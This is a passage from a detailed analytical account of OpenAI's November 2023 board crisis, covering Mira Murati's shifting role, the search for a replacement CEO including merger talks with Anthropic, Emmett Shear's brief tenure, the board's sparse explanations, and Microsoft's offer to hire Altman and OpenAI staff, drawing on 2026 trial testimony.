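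Altman asked to join the meeting, but Murati said the board didn't want him there. He offered to "just walk away" if that would help, and mentioned possible "crazy lawsuits" against him. She replied that the directors were convinced he had to leave and had explained all their reasons to her. Altman then asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and she told him that they wanted a new chief executive that night and that it would not be her. The replacement was Shear, described in the exchange as a "rando twitch guy". Murati hoped Nadella could help reverse the decision.

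Altman also asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati thought it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman's "hand on agi". She was summarizing other people's views for Altman late at night, so this is weak evidence of what the directors thought. It does suggest that she no longer saw herself as on their side, because she was telling the man they had dismissed, who was in touch with Nadella, about the board's meeting while the directors were still deciding what to do.

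By early Monday Murati was more hopeful. She texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" Murati said it seemed so, since Sutskever had signed "our petition". Hers was the first signature on it. Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the whole OpenAI team, because she was worried about losing researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk).

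One of the letter's complaints was that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company". Field points out that this fits badly with Toner's testimony that Murati had not wanted the job on the terms the board could offer. Both can be partly true, since Murati may have been willing to run OpenAI while arranging for Altman's return, but not as his permanent replacement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying Bloomberg, reports in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) that the board replaced her when she quickly began trying to bring Altman back.

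### Did Murati change sides?

Several facts suggest that Murati changed sides. She had discussed Altman's removal with Sutskever, supplied most of his evidence and taken her own doubts to the directors. On Thursday she learned that they were about to remove Altman, and she apparently did not refuse the interim post or warn him before he found out on Friday. By Monday she was the first person to sign a letter demanding that those directors resign. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, Tasha McCauley's view is that Murati got cold feet after the employees revolted. That page is an automated summary of an article on AOL, so the wording may not be McCauley's, but the view is close to Toner's.

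Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him, according to Khaleej Times. She said OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" at the time. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she also wanted him back because she thought the board's process was not transparent and could not be trusted. In June 2024, while she still worked for Altman, she made a related criticism, saying that OpenAI's nonprofit board "didn’t have accountability to anybody but themselves" (Kopytoff, 2024).

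The 2022 document supports her, because it asks Altman to change and does not suggest that he should go. Her testimony about the period after his return also supports her. She said he was still slow to make controversial decisions and still told people what they wanted to hear, so she had not been won over. She could have thought he was a bad manager and still wanted him back because firing him without warning would destroy the company.

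Her texts to Altman are less useful on this question than they look. She told him that the directors had walked her through "the issues with you", as though they were news to her, although some of them had come to the board from her. Perhaps she was hearing the full case for the first time. But she also had good reason not to mention her own part, since Altman might soon be her boss again and may not have known what she had given Sutskever. The messages to Scott and Nadella are better evidence because she had less to hide from them. They show that she was working against the board by Sunday and Monday, but not what she thought on Thursday.

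Sutskever's testimony is the main difficulty for Murati's account. If she and Sutskever discussed removing Altman for as long as he says, she knew what her screenshots might be used for, and "management concerns" does not fully describe what she was doing. Sutskever has no obvious reason to invent those conversations. But discussing a removal with someone who wants it is different from agreeing to carry it out, and neither he nor the directors have described her making a commitment.

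Murati probably changed what she did more than what she believed. She had serious grievances, helped people who were considering dismissing Altman, and went along with the decision when the directors told her about it. Once she saw what it was doing to the company, she worked to reverse it. If so, she was never a committed ally of the directors, who had a well-informed source and assumed she would also be willing to defend their decision.

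At a Bloomberg event in June 2026, Murati said that she acted quickly once she realised the board's decision might be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports her saying that protecting the mission and the team made each choice feel obvious. These remarks flatter her, and she made them as head of her own AI company. She was more self-critical in saying that she would have pushed harder for more information, more transparency and a better transition plan.

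### The outside candidates

With Murati unwilling to lead on the board's terms, the directors had to find someone from outside during a weekend. The Information counted four executives they had approached about the job:

- Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software platform GitHub
- Alex Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
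- Emmett Shear, co-founder of Twitch

Friedman and Wang did not take the job, and a sensible person could have had several reasons to refuse it. The board had been discussing terms for Altman's return since Saturday, so a new chief executive could have lost the post before starting. Senior researchers had already resigned. The board had given almost no public explanation for the firing, and its private explanation had gaps. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge that Toner conceded at the trial that the directors had not pulled Altman's or Brockman's personnel file. A successor would also have needed Microsoft's support from the first day, without knowing whether it was available.

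The negotiations with Altman and the search for his replacement also interfered with each other. Every report that Altman might return made the job less attractive to outsiders, and the search gave Altman reason to doubt that the board was negotiating seriously. He asked Murati why the directors had said all weekend that they wanted him back. Negotiating while searching for a replacement is a normal way to bargain, but it requires a credible alternative, which the directors did not yet have.

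Amodei was the only one of the four who had worked at OpenAI. He knew the research and some of the researchers, and he already ran a company that built competing models. The Information wrote that choosing him would in some ways have made sense, since he and others had left to found Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was commercialising too quickly. But employees angry about Brockman's treatment would hardly have been reassured by the appointment of Amodei, who had once wanted Brockman fired. It would also have convinced many people that Altman's removal was about slowing down.

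### The call with Anthropic

The approach to Amodei came with a proposal to merge OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information reported soon afterwards that the merger was the board's idea and part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Little more was known until OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about it in his deposition.

Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call on Saturday, or possibly Sunday. He was then on a second call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person. He remembered them expressing excitement and then raising practical difficulties. Drew's news report, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, led with the excitement. The difficulties mattered more because they ended the discussions, which Sutskever said lasted "extremely briefly".

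When the transcript came out, Toner called part of his testimony false in a social media post that Marketing AI Institute quotes. The table compares their accounts, including what she said at the trial.

| | Sutskever | Toner |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her | She was not the one who made the call happen |
| What the board discussed | A merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership | A merger, and Dario Amodei as OpenAI's chief executive |
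| What the other directors thought | They were "a lot more supportive" than he was, and Toner was the most supportive | She disagreed with his recollection of their support, but had thought it "an option worth considering" |

Some of the disagreement comes from an inaccurate summary of what Sutskever said. Marketing AI Institute says he identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he said only that she told the board about it and that he didn't know which side had made the first approach. Toner could have passed on a proposal that someone else had arranged. If she is right that she did not set up the call, and The Information is right that the approach came from the board, then D'Angelo or McCauley probably made it, since Sutskever opposed the merger.

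Sutskever and Toner also differ about how much the directors supported the merger. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal and, asked why, said only that he did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic. He was so firmly opposed that colleagues who were willing to listen may have sounded enthusiastic to him. When the lawyer asked if all of them had been supportive, he retreated to "none were unsupportive", and he could not definitely remember anyone advocating the merger. Toner has a motive to play down her interest, since OpenAI's lawyers had already used her October paper to suggest a tie to Anthropic. But her testimony that the merger was worth considering among "our set of difficult options" is a modest claim and fits both accounts fairly well. The directors seem to have been willing to explore the merger without having decided to pursue it.

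Sutskever didn't know what the practical obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute guesses that they were the two companies' complicated agreements with investors, which is plausible. Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI, and Anthropic had taken money from Amazon and Google, Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. Getting all these investors to agree could have taken months, and OpenAI's board needed a chief executive within days.

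According to Vocolife, Toner also testified that the whole executive team was threatening to resign when the board considered the merger, and that Murati's unwillingness to serve had pushed the directors towards more extreme options. If so, the directors discussed the merger because their first plan had failed, which counts against the theory that they removed Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic. If they had planned the merger, they would presumably have asked about the obstacles beforehand.

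Even a brief discussion did harm, though, because Sutskever learned that the other three were at least open to an outcome he strongly opposed, and they had enough votes to approve it without him.

### Emmett Shear

The directors settled on Shear on Sunday. He had run a large technology company, Twitch, and he was available. But he had no history with OpenAI's staff, and Murati's description of him to Altman suggests that he meant little to some of the people he was supposed to lead. In September 2023 he had also written on X that he favoured slowing AI development from a speed of ten to one or two. That view may have appealed to the directors, but it was awkward for someone taking over the company that was leading that development.

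Shear tried to address this in a public post on Monday. He wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He said he would not have accepted the job without their support for commercialising OpenAI's models. He also said the board had handled the removal and its communications very badly. In his first 30 days, he planned to hire an independent investigator to examine everything that had led up to that point, talk to employees, investors and customers, and rebuild the management team.

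Shear's plan could have helped the directors. He offered the staff a reason to wait, which nobody had done on Friday, and an inquiry under a new chief executive might have tested the complaints against Altman properly. But in presenting the plan he criticised the directors, who had appointed him. It might have persuaded some employees two days earlier, but nearly all of them were already signing a letter that called on the directors to resign.

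Bloomberg reported on Tuesday that Shear was threatening to leave unless the directors documented in writing why they had removed Altman. Murati had wanted something similar when she asked them to legitimise the decision. The directors had the Sutskever memo, but they had no good explanation for why its main source was now calling for Altman's return.

His threat carried weight because the board could not easily replace him. If Shear had quit, the directors would have been looking for a fourth chief executive in a week, with even less to offer than they had on Saturday. Instead, he took part in the talks that led to Altman's return and gave up the post after less than three days. He later said he was deeply pleased with the result. He did the job well, judged by whether OpenAI survived. But the directors had hired him to lead the company without Altman, and he had never committed to that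 if the evidence or the staff were against it.

### What the directors could have settled beforehand

The most useful thing Murati could have given the board was a clear answer, when asked directly, on whether she would tell the staff that she supported removing Altman. The board could also have asked whether she would stay for six months, whether she would say publicly that senior managers, including her, had raised serious complaints, and what she would need to see first. Toner's testimony suggests that at least some of this came up only after the removal, when Murati's conditions were already impossible to meet.

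Asking Murati a week earlier would have been risky, because she might have refused and told Altman. But the directors accepted that risk for a day when they told her on Thursday. Asking earlier would have prolonged the risk, but they would have learned that their intended chief executive did not think the case was ready. They could then have gathered better evidence, chosen someone else, or settled for a suspension, which Murati might have found easier to defend.

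The directors could also have made it a condition of the interim job that nobody rehire Altman or Brockman without the board's approval. This would not have made Murati loyal, and enforcing it might have meant dismissing her sooner, but the directors would have learned a good deal from her reaction on Thursday about what she was likely to do on Sunday.

A second candidate was harder to arrange in secret, because any good outsider would have wanted to speak to Microsoft and a few senior managers before agreeing. The directors could still have approached one person in confidence, shared the evidence, and agreed on terms that would apply only if Murati declined or failed. Shear's conditions were modest. He wanted the reasons in writing, an independent inquiry and support for the commercial business, and the board could have prepared all three in October, when it had weeks rather than hours.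 If a candidate had asked for the evidence then, the directors would also have learned early how it looked to someone who had not spent months worrying about Altman.

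## What the board told staff, Microsoft and the public

Murati and Shear both wanted the board to explain its reasons in a form they could defend. Between Friday and Sunday, Altman, reporters, employees, senior managers and Microsoft also asked what he had done. The board published one statement and sent the staff another, but neither gave an example of Altman misleading anyone.

Explanations of the collapse often start with the directors' silence. It did them a lot of harm, but Murati and Sutskever, who were among the people who knew the most about the directors' reasons, also signed the staff letter.

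### Friday's announcement

Altman was the first to ask the board for its reasons. He testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and that they weren't going to get into why. By his account, which Field and Lopatto reported from the courtroom, he warned them that announcing his removal in a blog post would throw the company into chaos and was "a terrible way to execute" the decision. He said they replied that it was too late to stop. His account is favorable to him, but the announcement that followed was just as brief about his conduct.

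In the statement OpenAI (2023) posted that day, the board devoted two sentences to what Altman had done wrong. It said that he was "not consistently candid" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job, and that they had lost confidence in him. The directors wrote much more about Murati's qualifications and said they expected a "seamless transition". They said Brockman would be "stepping down as chairman" but keeping his job, as though he had agreed to this, and gave no reason.

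The phrase "deliberative review process" also suggested more than the directors could show, since a reader would probably have imagined an inquiry with findings. The four directors had deliberated for weeks, but mostly with one another. At the trial, according to Field and Lopatto, Toner acknowledged that the board had not given Altman or Brockman a chance to tell his side and had taken no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers.

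The Associated Press (2023) asked a company spokesperson what the lack of candour concerned and got no immediate reply. The updated version of SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported the departures of Brockman and three others as well as the removal.

A company that dismisses a famous founder without notice usually has a scandal to hide, so many outsiders looked for one. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director and an investor in the company who also sat on Microsoft's board, called around to find out whether Altman had committed a clear offence such as embezzlement or sexual harassment, and found nothing. Microsoft had learned of the plan only moments beforehand, and Nadella testified that the company sought clarity from the board, according to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

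The vague wording hurt the directors. It made Altman look guilty of something terrible, which angered the people who liked him, and when nothing terrible turned up, it made the directors look as if they had no case.

### The staff meeting and Lightcap's memo

Sutskever took employees' questions at a company-wide meeting on Friday. According to The Information, one employee asked whether the removal was a coup or a hostile takeover. Sutskever said he understood the choice of word but disagreed with it, because the board had done its duty to the nonprofit's mission. When another asked whether removing people behind closed doors was a good way to run such an important company, he conceded it was not ideal.

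These answers addressed whether the board had the right to act, which it did, but didn't explain what Altman had done. It was also hard for Sutskever to explain this to employees, because most of his written evidence came from Murati, who was now interim chief executive and had not told staff about her part.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo, which Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed in full. He wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that managers had since had "multiple conversations" with the board to understand its reasons. He said "definitively" that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety, or security and privacy practices, and attributed it to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

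Lightcap probably meant to calm people, and the memo did rule out a crime, but it left the directors with a very weak public case. Employees had a senior manager's word that the board had fired Altman over poor communication, which most people would expect a board and a chief executive to sort out between themselves. Lightcap gave Murati, the board's appointee, the managers' "full support", but in the next sentence he criticised the board by telling employees that "we still share your concerns" about the process.

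The memo also conflicts with what directors said later. Toner complained that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and had not disclosed his role in an investment fund, and both complaints are hard to separate from "safety" and "financial" practices. The directors may have objected to what Altman told them about safety but not to OpenAI's safety practices themselves, which would reconcile the two accounts. Perhaps they told Lightcap this and he shortened it. But a director who wanted employees to know that Altman had misinformed the board about safety needed to correct the memo quickly, and the board's next statement didn't mention safety.

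Lightcap was himself a source for the case against Altman, perhaps unknowingly, because the Sutskever memo's claim about Y Combinator came from a conversation he had with Murati.

The board did not explain its decision further over the weekend. On Monday, Fortune reported that nobody had verified the precise reasons for Altman's removal, and that one leading theory was that the board feared he was moving too quickly. Lightcap had ruled out safety practices as a reason two days earlier, but without a better explanation from the board, people kept believing the theory that seemed most natural.

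Altman's side had a shorter and more memorable story of his firing than the directors did. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice.

### The meetings with senior managers

The managers' questions soon turned into an ultimatum. According to the summary of Keach Hagey's account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain its decision or resign, and threatened to quit if it did neither. The directors stayed and the managers did not quit immediately, but the board could no longer count on the managers to explain its decision to their teams.

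At one of these meetings, Toner made the remark that employees later quoted against the board in the staff letter. Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked Sutskever at his deposition whether he remembered Toner telling employees that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever did, but he recalled her saying it at a meeting between the directors and the executive team. The executives, he said, had argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered with "something to the effect of that it is consistent", and he thought she had put it even more directly.

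Sutskever could not remember how he reacted to Toner's remark at the time. He testified that he could imagine extreme hypothetical circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but he disagreed with Toner that this was true in November 2023, when his answer was "definitely" no.

Toner came closest to explaining the firing in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that December. She said the goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", and called it a "very unusual organization" because of its nonprofit purpose, as Fortune (2023) reported. She also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back. A lawyer for OpenAI had told the directors they could be in breach of their legal duties if the company fell apart. If Toner meant that warning, she was disputing what those duties were, and she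 had a point. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, the directors of a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity may have to close a business that works against that purpose.

But it was a disastrous answer to the managers, who had come to hear why they should accept the decision. Toner was discussing whether the company's destruction would be acceptable. She could have argued that OpenAI would survive without Altman, but that required a plan for running it without him, and the directors' plan was already failing. Murati may well have had this remark in mind when she texted Altman on Sunday that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

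### Sunday's message

By Sunday evening the directors had chosen Shear, and Toner announced the appointment to the whole staff on Slack. The board also issued its second statement that day, probably in the same message. In the statement, which Field quotes, the board said it "firmly stands by its decision as the only path" to defend OpenAI's mission, and that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company as it was supposed to.

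This statement was slightly better than Friday's because it put more emphasis on why Altman's candour mattered, which was that a board cannot oversee a company if the chief executive keeps things from it. But it gave no example of what he had kept from the board, and employees had been waiting two days for one.

The directors' claim that removing Altman was "the only path" was also hard to believe, because they had spent the weekend discussing terms for his return.

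Murati refused to sign the statement. If the directors had persuaded her to, employees would have learned that a manager they trusted, who worked with Altman every day, also had trouble believing him. Instead, they learned that the board had replaced her, and by the next morning hundreds of them had signed the letter.

### Why the directors said so little

There are three usual explanations for the silence, and the evidence for them is uneven.

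The first is legal advice. The directors reportedly kept the Friday announcement short because their lawyers told them to. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, which relays a post from The Verge's trial coverage, suggests that Toner's and McCauley's testimony points to poor legal guidance and leaves open whether the board sought any. Toner had partly answered that question in 2024, when she said the directors had told almost nobody in advance except their legal team. It is less clear what those lawyers advised once the managers began demanding an explanation.

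The OpenAI board needed to persuade people, and a statement written to be safe in court was unlikely to do that. Lawyers often recommend saying as little as possible in a dismissal, because a vague statement gives the other side less to sue over. That advice is sensible for a company whose staff will stay regardless.

The second explanation is that the directors were protecting the people who had complained. Hagey reports that they felt unable to disclose how much of their evidence had come from Murati. This fits with Toner's complaint that Murati did not tell her team about her own role, which implies that the directors had been leaving it to Murati to speak up. Toner has also said that many employees were scared to go against Altman because they had seen him retaliate against others. If she is right, a source named by the directors could have lost their job once Altman returned, and by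 Saturday his return was a real possibility.

The third possible explanation for the board's silence, fear of litigation, has the least evidence behind it. Altman mentioned "crazy lawsuits" in his texts to Murati, but he was worried about the board suing him. Toner described a legal warning to the directors about what would happen if the company collapsed, but she presented it as pressure to reinstate Altman, not as a reason for keeping quiet. The warning may still have made them more careful about what they said in public.

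None of these reasons required complete silence. The directors could have protected Murati and still described what Altman had told *them*.

### What Toner and McCauley said later

Toner waited until May 2024 to give examples. She wrote on X that her interview on the TED AI Show was her first long one since the investigation into the crisis had closed. She disputed the rumour that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board and blamed years of Altman withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said she still could not share every example.

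Hetzner thought that Toner's remarks alone could look like sour grapes, but that similar accusations made them more credible. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, had just resigned and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". The actress Scarlett Johansson suspected that OpenAI had imitated her voice after she refused to provide it, but the company disputed this. These complaints may have made the public more willing to believe Toner, but neither is evidence that Altman misled his board.

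Ortutay and O'Brien quote Toner's testimony under oath, in which she described a pattern related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The central accusation had not changed since the first announcement. This counts in the directors' favour, because people who invent a justification afterwards tend to improve on the one they first gave.

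Accounts emphasize different reasons for Altman's removal. One of The Verge's live posts from the trial gives the startup fund as the primary reason, although Toner also testified that there was no single cause. Hetzner writes that matters came to a head over Toner's research paper, but Toner thinks the paper's role has been overplayed.

The testimony also added detail to the dispute over that paper. According to Field and Lopatto, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should leave the board, but that director said she had never said so. She was presumably McCauley, the only other woman on the board by then. If this is accurate, two of the four directors could have established, just by talking to each other, that Altman had said something false.

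Several of the directors' complaints outside the Sutskever memo concerned things that Altman had said, or failed to say, to them. Critics of the board describe its evidence as second-hand, which is fair for much of the memo but not for these complaints. The table shows the evidence the directors could have used in November 2023.

| Complaint | Who or what could have supported it | Would it have exposed a manager? |
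|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | The directors | No |
| The board had no warning of ChatGPT's release | The directors, and Zilis, who was on the board at the time | No |
| Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 that it had not approved | The directors at the meeting, and the documents Toner asked for afterwards | Probably not |
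| Altman misreported one director's view of Toner to another | Sutskever and the director he had misquoted | No |
| Altman misreported a lawyer's view of whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review | Murati and Jason Kwon, the lawyer | Yes |
| Altman undermined his managers and set them against each other | Murati and other managers | Yes |

The board's complaint that it wasn't told about ChatGPT before the launch is the easiest to explain away, because OpenAI had treated the product internally as a low-key research preview and the underlying model had been available to developers for months. But Field and Lopatto reported that Zilis testified the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about hearing nothing beforehand. Her testimony should be treated with some caution because she is close to Musk, but she was not one of the four directors who removed Altman and had no need to defend their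 decision.

The GPT-4 complaint was stronger, and the board could have explained it to employees in one sentence: a director had checked a safety claim Altman made to the board and found it was wrong. In December 2022 Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved several features of the upcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the most controversial features had not been approved, including one that let customers retrain the model for specific tasks.

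Even the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo had support beyond Murati's word. When she asked Kwon about it on Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression", which backed up part of what she had told Sutskever. OpenAI has since described the matter as "not a big deal".

### Altman's answer to the charges

Altman has never accepted that he deceived the directors. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the jury, and he attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings", according to Wang. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations against him. The directors are partly responsible for his not knowing, because they had refused to tell him what the accusations were.

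Altman did give a specific answer about the startup fund. He testified that he had held the position temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without equity in OpenAI, and anyone else holding it would have created tax problems. He said he never received any money from the fund. This plausibly explains why he held the position and makes greed an unlikely motive. But Toner's complaint was that he had not told the board, and the tax problems do not explain why he didn't.

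In a tense call after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call recall him saying, "I can't change my personality." One director took this to mean that he lied to people and was not going to stop. Altman says he doesn't remember the exchange and may have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. He has attributed some of the criticism to having been too eager to avoid conflict, especially early in his career.

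Altman's wish to avoid conflict could explain several of the complaints. A manager who dislikes disagreement may tell two people what each wants to hear, and they will feel lied to when they talk to each other. It is a weaker explanation for why Altman would tell Sutskever that a colleague wanted Toner gone, if the colleague had said no such thing, because that would have created a conflict.

"Misunderstandings" is hard to disprove for any single incident, and employees in November 2023 had no chance to see the incidents side by side.

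### Whether fuller reasons would have worked

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, argues in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that the removal would have succeeded if those behind it had been open about their reasons from the start and otherwise carried it out well. He thinks Murati could have become the permanent chief executive. He blames Sutskever and Murati as well as the board, because neither would tell employees what they were upset about, and he considers Murati's refusal to support the directors especially damaging.

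People's behavior gives some support for this. The managers asked for an explanation before they threatened to quit. Murati testified that the board "wasn't transparent with regard to firing Sam", and Shear was prepared to run the company if the directors put their reasons in writing. This suggests that they might have accepted a good answer. Employees who hear nothing from the board and a lot from Altman's friends will also tend to believe his friends.

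Murati's and Sutskever's actions weaken the argument that the board could have won over staff by explaining its reasons. On Sunday, Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She already knew much of the evidence, and she still wanted him back. Sutskever, who had written the longest version of the case, changed sides within a day of that text. These two had done the most to assemble the case, and even the full version did not keep their support. A summary was therefore unlikely to persuade hundreds of employees who liked Altman and were afraid for the company.

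Employees would also have asked Murati whether the board's claims were true. In 2026 she said that everything she had shared with the board was accurate and that she stood behind it. If she had said so that Friday, a short list of incidents might have been convincing. Without her confirmation, a public list could even have made things worse, because Altman would have had an innocent explanation for each item and Murati, as interim chief executive, would have declined to contradict him.

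The directors' best option was probably to publish the incidents they had witnessed themselves, starting with the GPT-4 approvals, and promise an outside inquiry into the rest. This would have protected Murati and given managers something to tell their teams. It would have worked best on people who were undecided and willing to wait a few weeks. Many employees were neither, and a better statement could not have brought back the colleagues who had already resigned.

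## Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and the staff

On Friday, Microsoft promised to work with Murati. Overnight into Monday, it announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, which gave employees who distrusted the board a company they could join together. By Tuesday, it was publicly offering a job to everyone at OpenAI.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI in three rounds: $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion, according to GeekWire. Nadella told the jury that the return could just as easily have been zero.

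Microsoft, worth almost $3 trillion, could survive losing $13 billion, but replacing OpenAI's research would have been harder. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He called the decision a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". By November 2023, Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into products from Office 365 to GitHub (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*).

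Bill Gates had argued against relying on OpenAI and wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI. Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, drove the decision to invest anyway. Both handled Microsoft's response in November 2023, so they were also defending their earlier judgement.

Microsoft had some protection. It supplied the computers OpenAI ran on, held an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, and could place 20 of its own employees inside the company, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). During the crisis Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He explained at the trial that "below" meant computing, "above" meant products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and "around" meant the interface through which developers use the models. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft could have kept selling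 what already existed, but it could not have used its contracts with OpenAI to make the researchers stay and build the next model.

Microsoft also had legal power over OpenAI, although it had no seat on the board. According to a 2019 internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found in court filings, Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. Investors voted on these in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had put in 85 percent. A Microsoft executive testified that the rights covered OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, so they were probably in force in 2023. If so, the directors would have needed Microsoft's consent to merge with Anthropic, but apparently not to dismiss Altman.

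GeekWire reports that, under the terms at the time, OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. Nadella therefore had reason to care who sat on the board, regardless of what he thought of Altman.

### Ten to fifteen minutes' notice

Murati phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired. In an email to colleagues, Scott wrote that she sounded as if "she had been run over by a truck". Internal Tech Emails, which publishes documents from the case, dates a message from Scott about the firing to 7:31 on Sunday morning.

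No director seems to have called Microsoft beforehand. Nadella testified that one should have, because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Murati was a poor choice of messenger because she had known about the removal for less than a day, was not convinced that the directors had justified it, and could not speak for them.

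Microsoft's shares fell almost 2 percent within minutes of the announcement, from $373 to $367. Nadella had to reassure investors and customers before anyone had explained the decision to him. He wrote that day that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" and remained committed "to Mira and the team", but he did not mention Altman. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) includes this post and his later ones.

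Nadella had promised only to continue a partnership that Microsoft was in no position to end, but a director reading his statement on Friday evening could have thought that the company was going along with the change in leadership.

### From the first text to the offer to everyone

GeekWire describes messages in which Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday, less than 20 hours after the board dismissed him, to suggest a call. Altman was already on the phone with the board, so Nadella told him to call afterwards and added, "I have one idea."

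By 8:25 that evening Microsoft had a plan for a new subsidiary, and Nadella sent Altman a message from Smith describing it. The lawyers had named the company Microsoft RAI Inc., for "responsible artificial intelligence", and had the papers ready to file when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

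Microsoft was preparing a place for Altman and his team more than a day before Nadella announced anything, and Altman knew this when he went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. The directors may not have known, in which case Altman had a much better alternative to a deal than they realised.

Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported that by Sunday afternoon the talks had stalled over the board's membership and role. By then, Nadella had sided with Altman in rejecting D'Angelo's compromise.

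The board then chose Shear. At about midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new advanced AI research team. In the same statement he said Microsoft looked forward to getting to know Shear and working with OpenAI's new leaders, even though it was hiring away the people Shear would need.

Investors welcomed the move, and by midday on Monday Microsoft's shares had reached a record $378, making the company worth $63 billion more than at Friday's close. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, called the hiring a "World Series of Poker move for the ages".

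Altman's move to Microsoft was already less certain than it looked. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reports that Nadella avoided the question when Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked him on Monday whether Altman was technically a Microsoft employee. When CNBC asked him the same day whether OpenAI's staff would stay or come to Microsoft, he said, "I'm open to both options" (transcript, NBCUniversal News Group). The Verge's *Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that the move "isn't a done deal". Neowin's *Believe it or not, Sam Altman might actually return to OpenAI* (2023) quotes a post in which Altman said that his and Nadella's top priority was still to make sure OpenAI thrived, an unusual statement from someone about to set up a competing laboratory.

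The offer had grown by Monday, when the staff letter was published. It said Microsoft had assured employees that there were positions for all of them at the new subsidiary. On Tuesday Scott made the offer publicly in a post on X addressed to "my partners at OpenAI". The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign* reported that he told them that "if needed" they had a role at Microsoft "that matches your compensation". By then Altman was also consulting Nadella, Scott and Smith by text about who should join OpenAI's new board.

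### The $25 billion estimate

Microsoft calculated that taking on OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, including the employees' pay and their unvested equity, the stakes in OpenAI they had been promised but did not yet fully own. Nadella confirmed the figure in his deposition, and The American Bazaar gives nearly the same figure from his trial testimony. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, instead reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. The two figures may be different versions of the same estimate. Either is about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

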